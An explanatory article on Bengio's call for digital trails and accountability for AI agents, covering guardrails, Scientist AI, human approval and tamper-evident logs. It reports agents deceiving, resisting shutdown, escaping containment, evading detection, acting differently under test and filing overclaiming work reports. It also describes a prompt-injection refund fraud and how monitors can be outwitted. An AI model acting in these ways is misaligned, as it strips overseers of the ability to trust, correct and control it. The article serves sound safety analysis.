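# Yoshua Bengio's call for digital trails and accountability for AI agents

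## What Bengio said in Singapore and what AI agents are

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions over several steps, using software tools, to reach a goal someone has set. In May 2026 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in Singapore that such agents need far stronger guardrails, or measures that limit, check or stop what they do, before businesses deploy them at scale. In particular, he asked for digital trails and clear accountability over who controls the agents. Digital trails are lasting records from which people can trace an agent's actions and the authority for them. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

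The Straits Times reported Bengio's call in *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents*, published on or before 22 May. The line beneath the headline adds that he was also contributing to discussions for the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that AI scientists from several countries draw up together. Neither the headline nor that line defines a digital trail or specifies who should keep one, for how long, and who may read it. A trail could be anything from a text file on a company's own server to a protected register open to regulators, and these would differ greatly in cost and in what they could prove.

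### Bengio and the Singapore meetings

Bengio was born in France in 1964, moved to Montréal at about twelve and studied computer science at McGill University, as he told the Canada School of Public Service. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The award recognised work that helped make deep neural networks central to computing, according to RBC, a Canadian bank that interviewed him for its podcast. These networks are programs that learn from data through many layers of simple calculations, and today's AI agents use models of this kind.

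Bengio was warning about agents before he spoke in Singapore. In an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described agents that deceive people, act to preserve themselves and escape human control. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit research group, with about $30 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its first project was Scientist AI, a system meant to serve as a guardrail for agents, according to The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025). The governments of Canada and Germany have since put in 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). So Bengio has a professional stake in one kind of guardrail, but trails and named controllers are not LawZero's product, and a company could adopt both without using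 Scientist AI.

By January 2026 he had become more hopeful about a technical solution, telling Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence that he chairs, came out the next month. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel. "There were a number of concerns that were only theoretical until this year," he said at the time, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, referring to early signs of deception and cheating in leading models. Four months after Singapore, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Digital trails are a modest request by comparison, because a business could start on them without waiting for a treaty.

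Bengio and many of his colleagues were in Singapore that week for two events. From 17 to 19 May, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator, held a conference on AI safety research on the island of Sentosa. The conference aimed to update the Singapore Consensus, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), divided the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, opened the main conference on 18 May. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said AI was "moving beyond chatbots and search tools" into healthcare, finance and public services.

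The second event was ATxSummit, a large technology conference on 20 and 21 May. Two years earlier, its speakers had talked about smart cities and digital transformation. Chng (2026) reported in *Governance, trust and the rise of agentic AI* that the conversations this time centred on accountability. Bengio warned there about misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. He was also scheduled for a half-hour conversation with Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, listed in the programme as ATxSG's *Fireside Chat*. The Straits Times' headline and standfirst don't link the remarks about digital trails to a particular session.

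The new edition of the Consensus, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July. Bengio sat on its fourteen-member steering committee. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, and two are close to what he had asked for in May. "Traceable identity" means being able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authority. "Auditability" means that authorised people can reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions afterwards. More than a hundred people contributed to the Consensus, so it is evidence of what specialists could agree on, but only indirect evidence of Bengio's own views.

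### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around an AI model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text in response to text. The model cannot send a payment or open a file by itself, so ordinary software carries out these actions for it. The software gives the model a goal, a list of tools (a customer database, an email account, a payment system) and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model then produces either a message or a request to use one of the tools. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model signals that the task is complete, the agent reaches a limit or a person steps in.

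In an invented example, a retailer puts an agent in charge of refunds and allows it to refund up to $50 per order without asking anyone. A fraudster places 400 orders through accounts he controls. One evening he sends the agent an email that looks like a notice from the retailer's own warehouse and lists all 400 orders as lost in transit. The agent looks up the first order, finds a payment of $45, requests a refund of $45, gets a confirmation from the payment system and goes on to the next order. By morning it has made 400 refunds of $45, each within its $50 limit, and the retailer has lost $18,000.

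The figures are realistic. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a product demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25 and handled one for $18.

Every part of the retailer's system worked mechanically, in that the software executed the requests it received and the model worked towards its goal. The problem was the email, which entered the running account alongside the retailer's genuine instructions. In a closely related trick, which security researchers call prompt injection, an attacker plants hidden instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent that reads email from strangers is vulnerable to both.

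A chatbot built on the same model would have read the same email and drafted a recommendation to refund 400 orders. A clerk would then have had to make the refunds, and would probably have telephoned the warehouse before finishing them. Because a person has to act on a chatbot's output, the business gets a human check without having to plan for it. Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents* likewise distinguishes older generative AI, which produces outputs for a human to act on, from agents, which break a task into parts, choose between alternatives and adapt when their first approach fails. According to Chng, Janet George of Mastercard said at ATxSummit that a person can work around a badly labelled spreadsheet, while an agent may make a wrong assumption about it and carry on.

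The boundary between chatbots and agents is less sharp than this suggests. The Consensus defines an agent partly by its working "with little to no human oversight", and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other authors use other definitions. A chatbot that searches the web is already using a tool, while a refund agent that needs a clerk's approval for every payment is, for practical purposes, a chatbot. People choose how freely an agent acts. Someone at the retailer set the limit of $50 per order. The night's total had no limit; perhaps the same person decided that, or perhaps nobody in particular did.

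### Who stands behind an agent

Several organisations are usually involved in a single agent. The model developer trains the AI model. A system provider builds a working agent out of that model and a set of tools. The deployer, here the retailer, uses the agent for its own purposes. The retailer is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. But when a bank offers its customers an agent that pays their bills, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal. A cloud company provides the computers that run the agent, and a payment company moves the money. One firm may fill several of these roles. The chain grows longer when an agent hands part of its task to another agent along with limited authority to act, which is called delegation.

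Third parties, at the far end, chose neither the agent nor its limits. The refund case doesn't harm them, because the retailer loses its own money. If the fraudster's email had instead led the agent to charge 400 genuine customers $45 each, the total loss would be the same, but it would fall on third parties, who would have to work out which of four or five companies to complain to.

The Consensus divides prevention among these organisations and holds that none of them can make an agent trustworthy alone. For example, it asks model developers to test the model against attack before release, agent developers (the system providers) to test the whole agent, and deployers to test the particular tools they have connected to it. In the refund case, only the retailer knew that warehouse notices and strangers' emails arrived in the same inbox. The system provider might reply that it had warned customers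 about this, and the retailer that it had bought a finished product and expected it to be safe. Both could be right, which is a large part of why Bengio's question about who controls an agent is hard to answer.

### The argument in outline

Bengio's demands are the conclusion of an argument. The premises can be found in the Consensus, in legal commentary and in his own statements on other occasions. Put together, they run roughly like this:

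1. Agents act with little human supervision.
2. Some of their actions do harm.
3. Afterwards, people struggle to trace the harm to its cause or to make anyone answer for it.
4. Digital trails and named controllers would make both easier.
5. Businesses should therefore have them in place before they deploy agents widely.

Supervision is scarce because companies buy agents largely to save human attention. Bengio and colleagues report that agents became more autonomous through 2025, and they point out that people get fewer chances to step in before an agent's mistake takes effect. A deployer can restore some supervision by requiring approval for large or unusual actions. The premise that supervision is scarce is therefore stronger for agents as companies want to use them than for agents in general.

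There was still fairly little evidence of harm in May. The Consensus cites early research in which agents carried out unauthorised actions for people who did not own them. More evidence came over the summer. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. In the refund fraud, by contrast, a criminal deceives an agent that is otherwise working as intended. A record of actions would help investigators in both cases, but a reliable one is much harder to keep when the agent may be trying to hide what it does.

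In the refund case, the harm is partly hard to trace. The payment system will list all 400 refunds to the second, so the retailer will know by the next morning where the money went. But it may well not know why the model accepted the email, or who decided that a limit per order was enough. Singapore Law Watch's opinion article *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers* compares agents with employees, who have a known role, known access and a manager. It describes an agent that appears on no register as "an unvetted contractor with building access and no sign-in sheet". That description overstates the problem for a shop with one refund agent, but it fits a large company whose departments have each set up their own agents, or an agent that turns up on another firm's website with no sign of whom it works for. Bengio was right to ask for accountability as well as digital trails, because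 a trail can show what happened without settling who has to answer for it.

It is less clear how much harm digital trails or named controllers would prevent. A perfect record of the night's refunds would have saved the retailer money only if someone had been reading it at the time. Trails and named controllers prevent harm mostly indirectly. A manager who knows she will have to explain any losses, and that there will be a record of them, has a reason to set a nightly cap beforehand. Much of the case for accountability depends on whether managers actually behave this way, which is an empirical question. Bengio asked for stronger guardrails in general, including trails and accountability, so his position allows for both the record and the cap, though a sceptic could say the retailer needs only the cap.

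The word "before" is the most contestable part of Bengio's call. Businesses were already using agents when he spoke, as Chng reported from the summit, and delay hurts firms that would gain from using them. One reply is that safeguards speed up adoption. Teo told the safety conference that Singapore does not regard safety as a brake on innovation, and the Consensus lists doubts about agents' reliability and security among the barriers to their use. This reply is plausible, but neither source offers measurements to support it. Both also have an interest in it, since Singapore's government wants to promote the country as a trusted place for AI and the researchers want funds for safety work. A better reply is that Bengio's condition applies to deployment at scale, which leaves room for trials. If the retailer had limited its agent to 20 refunds a day, it could have lost at most $1,000 a day while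 it learned how the agent responds to a forged email.

Singapore's government had started working on these questions before Bengio spoke. It introduced a governance framework for agents on 22 January 2026, which Withers describes in *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*. In May it released a paper on who should be liable for harm that agents cause, which Rajah & Tann discusses in *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. On 4 November, the minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

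## Guardrails that stop harm before it happens

Bengio asked for stronger guardrails, a term with a narrow and a wide meaning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses it narrowly, for mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before they can affect the real world. Bengio used it very widely in his September comparison with nuclear arms controls, which appeared in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Businesses mostly need something in between. A spending cap, for example, is a guardrail because it limits what an agent can do, even though it doesn't verify the agent's outputs.

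### Which guardrails would have stopped the refund fraud

A business can set limits before an agent starts, check or interrupt it while it works, or respond after the harm is done. The retailer whose agent paid 400 fraudulent refunds of $45 overnight could have tried any of these, with very different results.

| When | Measure | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Limit of $50 per order, which the retailer had | None: the loss is $18,000 |
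| Before | Cap of $1,000 on each night's total | The agent stops after 22 refunds and the loss is $990 |
| Before | Permission to refund only orders that the warehouse's own database lists as lost | No loss, because the email changes nothing in the database |
| Before | Testing in a restricted environment, such as a copy of the shop's systems where no real money moves | No loss, if a tester thinks of sending a forged notice and the retailer fixes the flaw |
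| During | A clerk's approval for every refund | Probably a small loss, but a clerk has to work through the night |
| During | Automated monitoring for unusual patterns | Depends on how many similar refunds it takes to raise an alarm |
| During | Stop switch | None until somebody notices |
| After | Records | None that night, though they may help to recover money |
| After | Sanctions | None that night, though they may discourage the next fraudster |

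The nightly cap and the limit per order are equally easy to program, but a fraudster can get around the limit per order by placing many small orders. The nightly cap prevents this because it applies to the total. But if the warehouse really lost 400 parcels one day, 378 honest customers would have to wait until somebody raised the cap.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest similar restrictions for far more powerful systems. Developers could narrow an AI's knowledge, or limit the scope of its actions or how far ahead it can plan.

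A cap is a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails and contrasts them with neural ones, in which a second AI model judges what the agent reads or does. With a cap of twenty-two refunds, the software blocks the twenty-third even if a persuasive email convinces the agent to issue it. But a fixed rule covers only the situations its author foresaw.

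A judging model can handle situations that nobody listed in advance. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that operate a computer, includes such a guardrail. Before each action, the judging model receives the original instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another.

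Such a guardrail might well have allowed all 400 refunds, because each one was part of the agent's job and under the limit. The harm came from their total and from an email that the judging model would have had to identify as a forgery.

In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio criticized both kinds of monitor that AI companies use now. One is a small model that predicts particular harms, and a more capable agent may find a loophole in it. The other is a full-sized model, which is harder to outwit but may have hidden goals of its own because companies train it much as they train the agent. He compared the second kind to a corruptible prison guard.

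### Whether a digital trail is a guardrail

A digital trail can reduce harm, most quickly through detection. It isn't a guardrail in either sense of the word, because it doesn't limit, check or stop anything by itself, but a guardrail can use it. A nightly cap on refunds, for example, works only if the software keeps a running count of the refunds it has made, and that count is a record. The entries that an investigator reads in the morning can therefore also support a guardrail during the night, if a program reads them as they arrive.

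A trail also lets people learn from an incident. The retailer finds the forged notice, sees that the agent should have checked the warehouse database, and changes the agent's permissions. If the retailer publishes its findings, other shops can make the same change before they suffer a similar $18,000 loss.

Finally, fear of being held responsible for a loss can restrain managers and fraudsters, though how much depends largely on who has to pay. It is much less clear what could restrain the agent itself, which matters if agents sometimes cause harm even when no fraudster has misled them.

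### Why training may produce agents that lie and cheat

On 9 September, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the summer's incidents with agents a preview of what losing control of AI looks like. His essay of 11 September offers hypotheses about their causes and traces the behaviour to the way companies train their models.

Developers first train a model to imitate text that people wrote. Those people were pursuing goals, so the patterns the model reproduces reflect goals too. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes behaviour more likely if it earns a good score. They use it to improve the model's reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach it to complete tasks with tools, and to make it behave in ways that human raters approve of. After training, the system acts as if it were still collecting rewards. Bengio calls such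 systems "goal-seeking", which he uses as shorthand for a mechanism, without implying anything about consciousness.

Scoring can make a model dishonest, because raters often prefer flattery to the truth and a model can also score well by withholding information from them. Cheating may have a similar origin. In Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, a commentary on the essay, the journalist Josh Marshall points out that trainers who reward one behaviour may also be rewarding another without noticing. Coordination is useful whenever several agents have overlapping goals. Bengio explains resistance to shutdown similarly, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

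It can be hard to tell whether an AI system's behavior comes from imitation or reward. Bengio's best evidence for imitation, which he gave in the 80,000 Hours interview, comes from experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other systems from shutdown. It isn't obvious how this would have earned them any reward, whereas people often protect their own kind. The finding fits his hypothesis, but other explanations are possible.

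If he is right, measures taken after the harm are less effective. If a developer finds a deception in the records and trains the model to stop, the training rewards deception that leaves no trace as much as it rewards honesty, and the developer may not be able to tell which the model has learned. Bengio made a similar point about tests in the interview. The most advanced systems can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a company may apply one patch after another without knowing whether any of them worked.

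He also expects the misbehaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless companies change how they train their models. Lessons from a small incident might then come too late to prevent a large one. The case for sanctions against companies still holds, and Bengio says his account does not absolve developers, since they chose this way of training.

### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes building the guardrail from a different kind of AI, a Scientist AI, which would predict and explain events without pursuing goals. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and a means of acting on the world, and they propose to keep only the intelligence. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them, and reject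 the action if that probability is above a threshold. A vague rule has more plausible interpretations, so it would make the Scientist AI more cautious.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that training would have to meet. Developers would label most of the training text as claims that somebody made. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs would count as facts. A system trained on "someone wrote that the earth is flat" would learn to estimate whether the earth is flat, and would have no incentive to imitate the writer.

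The training must also never reward the system for the effects of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the match to be right. A system that is not rewarded for these effects has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

To decide whether to release an answer, the system estimates the probability of a specified harm if it does, p₁, and the probability of the same harm if it stays silent, p₀. It withholds the answer if

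log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose. Each term on the left is the logarithm of the odds of harm, so the formula measures how much the answer raises those odds.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the system estimates a 30% chance of harm from answering. If the chance would otherwise be 1%, answering raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, and the left side of the formula is about 3.7. A designer willing to accept at most a doubling of the odds would set α at about 0.7, so the system would refuse to answer.

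The same comparison can apply to an agent's actions. In *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Scientist AI forecasts the likely benefits and harms before the installation goes ahead. *AI Safety* treats this as one of several layers, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

The refund fraud shows why the idea is attractive. A Scientist AI should treat the email as the sender's claim that 400 orders were lost, and estimate how likely that is to be true. LawZero likewise expects planted instructions to lose their influence, because the system would register only that somebody wrote them. In the technical paper, Bengio and colleagues are more cautious and leave prompt injection, along with other hostile queries, outside their safety argument.

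That argument concerns a different danger, namely that training might accidentally produce a predictor with harmful goals of its own. Its central result is an upper limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is calculated by grouping all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective, then taking the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. In a made-up example where R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

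Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but they only argue that both factors are small. They reason that R is small because serious harm would take many false predictions that fit together, which few predictors would produce by chance. They reason that C is small because nothing in the training directly rewards such predictions. Experiments could test these assumptions, and much of the proposal's credibility will depend on the results.

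Even a perfect proof would not address most of a retailer's concerns. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse by people or unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and a shop's guardrail is far more likely to misjudge an email than to deliberately work against the owner. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges these limits, though in the same press release the group's research director, Iulian Serban, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for guarding the most advanced systems.

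LawZero's immediate aim is to build a tool that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero was still developing the system in July 2026, when it announced a gift of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate the system's main components (LawZero, 2026). On its research page, LawZero says it expects to provide guardrails for agents.

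Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version probably would not meet all the conditions of the mathematics, but that it could still reduce the risks and gain time. He accepted, as a rough estimate, that a monitor as capable as the agent would double the computing needed, though he thought a guardrail that specialises in predicting harm could need less.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection by proving that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. A guardrail would therefore have to be as capable as the system it guards. But if a trustworthy AI of equal ability existed, there would be little reason to use the untrustworthy one.

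Bengio concedes much of this. In the interview he said that if somebody trains an agent to beat an imperfect guardrail, there will always be a way round it. His long-term plan is to turn Scientist AI into an agent and train agent and guardrail together, which would make the untrusted agent unnecessary. In the meantime, the objection is weaker for ordinary business use. A guardrail that caught nine forged emails out of ten would be worth having, even though it would be a poor defence against an agent deliberately trying to get past it.

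### The limits of human approval

Many businesses would rather trust a person than a predictor. But in The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting for us* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim argue that while an employee may genuinely review ten AI decisions a day, nobody can review 10,000. Over an eight-hour day, that would leave just under three seconds for each decision.

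Reviewers also lose attention long before they run out of time. Lee and Lim warn that people who receive hundreds of requests a day will eventually click "approve" without thinking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, makes this more likely. For example, a clerk who has approved 200 correct refunds is less likely to question the next one.

An agent should ask for approval only when the stakes are high, which has to depend on the running total as well as on the size of each payment. Lee and Lim would let an assistant spend $20 on stationery by itself but would want it to ask before spending $20,000. That is sensible for single purchases, but if the retailer had required approval only for refunds above $50, the agent would still have made all 400 refunds without asking anybody.

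An automated guardrail can also limit how many cases a person has to review. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and the guardrail holds back 1% of them. A clerk who spends three minutes on each of those 100 cases needs five hours, which is a reasonable day's work. But the clerk won't see any fraud that the guardrail lets through.

Lee and Lim conclude that people should oversee the system as a whole and set its boundaries. For example, people don't approve each turn a driverless car makes, but they decide where it may drive and when to take it off the road. That seems right for most agents, as long as someone on duty can stop the system. The retailer had set a boundary for its agent, but nobody stayed on duty to stop it.

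### Guardrails before deployment at scale

One reason to put guardrails in place first is that copies of an agent share their flaws. A gullible clerk puts only one shop at risk. If 1,000 retailers use the same refund agent in the same way, a fraudster who fools it at one shop can use the same trick at the rest. At $18,000 per shop, the total loss would be $18 million. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a system provider that discovers the flaw can also correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with clerks.

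Speed is a weaker reason for preventive guardrails than it first appears. Issuing 400 refunds over a ten-hour night means one every 90 seconds, and a clerk could have kept up with that, but none was there. Some agents act far too fast for anyone to follow, but a business can often slow them down, and most customers will wait until morning for a $45 refund.

The strongest reason is that some harm is irreversible. A bank may recover part of the refunds, but nobody can make medical records private again after an agent has published them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a risk carefully before taking it if the harm could be catastrophic and its likelihood is unknown. They applied the principle to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, citing research on dangerous viruses as a precedent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that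 even a 1% chance of such a disaster was unacceptable to him. The principle doesn't apply in the same way to a refund agent with a nightly cap, because the retailer can calculate in advance the most it could lose in a night.

Waiting for a guardrail also costs money. If the refund agent saves the retailer $500 a day in staff time, a six-month delay would cost about $90,000, five times as much as the fraud. Whether to wait therefore depends on the guardrail. Setting a cap might take an afternoon, and it would be reckless to run the agent for even one night without one. Bengio has not asked businesses to wait for Scientist AI, which would prevent them all from deploying agents. In the interview, he described its early version as an addition to the monitors companies already have.

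Competition makes it harder for companies to wait voluntarily. Bengio said that an AI developer that puts safety first may fall out of the race, so taking risks is rational for each developer. Retailers face a milder form of this pressure, which is an argument for common rules. Those rules would have to rely on imperfect guardrails. At the launch of the International AI Safety Report, Transformer reported that methods for reducing the risks were not keeping up with AI's capabilities.

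Limited use lets a business learn about an agent without waiting for certainty. The Straits Times article cites Singapore's driverless vehicles, which operators are testing in the district of Punggol before any wider use. Small trials reveal common faults but often miss rare ones. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 300 tasks has only about a 26% chance of revealing it. A business that runs 100,000 tasks a day would see about 100 such mistakes daily. Trials are even less informative if an agent can detect that it is in one. They work best when the business keeps its caps in place and raises them gradually.

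Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out some agents. They sort systems into five levels by how much people leave to the model. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. The refund agent belongs on the fourth, where people decide which tools exist and the model decides which to use, when and how. On the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and control passes to the system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as people cede control, and they prefer agents that people still partly control.

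They reached this view by reviewing research and product marketing and considering how greater autonomy would affect values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. It is a reasoned judgement, and they don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Bengio objects more to hidden goals than to autonomy itself, so he can hope to build a safe agent out of Scientist AI.

The line that Mitchell and colleagues draw is also hard to apply. In their paper, written at the company Hugging Face, they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Programmers already use agents that write and run code, usually within limits. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether those limits hold. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got past theirs and broke into Hugging Face.

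## What a digital trail must record

When guardrails fail, as they did at OpenAI in July, people have to work out what the agents did. Many businesses already have some records, since the software that runs agents commonly stores part of their activity. But a record that helps a programmer find a fault may be of little use to a customer, an insurer or a court, because they didn't see what happened and have no reason to trust the business.

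### Logs, traces, audit trails and agents' own accounts

A log is a time-ordered list of recorded events. The retailer whose agent paid 400 fraudulent refunds has separate logs for its email server, its payment system and the software that runs the agent. A trace links the events of a single task across these logs, usually through a shared identifying number. The payment log lists the 400 refunds, for example, but only a trace connects them to the forged email. An audit trail is a record that a business keeps for an outside examiner, so it has to satisfy someone who suspects the business has changed or omitted something. Since Bengio also asked for accountability, his digital trails would have to meet this higher standard.

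An agent can also give its own account of what it did. If the retailer asks in the morning where the money went, the agent will probably give a fluent explanation, but Neely considers it "worth very little" in a dispute. The explanation is testimony that the model generates after the event, and somebody has to check it against records the model did not write.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which agents wrote software for real programmers. An agent's final report mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions. Leaving out an action isn't lying, and no programmer wants to read about every file an agent opened. But the further agents departed from their original plans, the more their reports tended to resemble those plans rather than the work. The study doesn't establish how often the reports were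 false. The researchers used an AI model to check individual claims, but it accepted 66 of a sample of 99, while a check by hand accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusions from its results.

Agents do make false reports. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". A log entry recording the upload's destination would have exposed the mistake. About 69% of the unfaithful claims in the paper's collection overstated what the agent had achieved. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of misalignment episodes. This evidence all comes from programming, and refund agents may do better or worse.

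### What an entry should contain

Bengio and colleagues advise agent developers to record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. An investigator also needs to know which version of the agent was running, what authority it relied on and whether a person approved the action. The table shows three invented entries from the refund fraud, one in each column.

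| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 11:20 | 14 April, 21:58 | 14 April, 22:00 |
| Who acted | Head of customer service | Refund agent 2.3, using model version 7.1 | Refund agent 2.3, using model version 7.1 |
| Instruction | None (her own decision) | "Deal with refund requests" | "Deal with refund requests" |
| Information read | None | Message 8213, from an address outside the company | Message 8213; order 5017, paid $45 |
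| Tool and inputs | Agent settings: limit per order $50, limit per night blank | Email: open message 8213 | Payment system: refund $45 on order 5017 |
| Result | Settings saved | Text listing 400 orders as lost | Refund confirmed |
| Authority | Manager's account | Permission to read the inbox | Limit set on 3 March |
| Human approval | None | None | None |

The March entry records who set the limit per order and that she left the limit per night blank. Nobody else approved her choice. The email entry shows that a message supposedly from the retailer's warehouse came from outside the company. The refund entry shows that the agent had read this message and the order but had not checked the warehouse's database, and that the refund was within its authority. A bank statement would contain only the time, the amount and perhaps the order number. An investigator who started with the night of the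 fraud would miss the March entry, which matters most for deciding who should answer for the loss.

Some of these fields are easy to leave out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working draft on agent identity that lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. The retailer's log could then contain 400 "refund" entries with no amounts. Running the agent again won't reliably recover the missing details, because its outputs are not exactly reproducible (*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, 2026).

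Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes they consult in later tasks. A fraudster could plant a false note weeks before it has any effect. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore recommends recording the full contents of any memory the agent can change, along with the source of any outside information it retrieves.

A digital trail needs a separate field for an agent's permissions because the agent's name doesn't show what it was allowed to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a method as recording permissions only if it does so explicitly.

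Approvals are harder to record than they seem. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision, according to *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Zhao uses an invented case to show why even this may not be enough. A firm promises that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and the agent's log records the confirmation. But the firm's policy requires a permission, issued by a separate server, that names the recipient and the exact document. The server has no such permission. The log therefore proves only that the chat software registered a confirmation under somebody's account. Even a proper permission would not prove that the approver had read the document.

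The timing of an entry affects what it can prove. If the software writes an entry only after a refund, the retailer can show that the refund happened but not that anything checked it first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, would require high-risk systems to write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. Writing another entry afterwards is also sensible, because if the second entry is missing, an investigator can tell that something went wrong after the first.

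### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake. For example, the head of customer service might want to change the March entry to show a nightly limit of $1,000. A tamper-evident log would let other people detect the change, though it would not prevent it.

The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, or hash, and a change to a single character produces a completely different one. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

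h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with an agreed value, h_0.

A toy version shows what happens when somebody changes an entry. Let H be the remainder after division by 97, let h_0 be 0, and let each entry be simply the amount of a refund. For three refunds of $45:

1. Joining 0 and 45 gives 045, and the remainder is 45.
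2. Joining 45 and 45 gives 4545, and the remainder is 83.
3. Joining 83 and 45 gives 8345, and the remainder is 3.

If somebody changes the first refund to $15, the hashes become 15, 90 and 24. The other two refunds are unchanged, but their hashes no longer match the stored ones. An examiner who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at the altered entry. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two different ones has a similar effect. With only 97 possible hashes, a forger could quickly find a false entry whose hash matches the stored one. Real systems such as *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, use the function SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible outputs.

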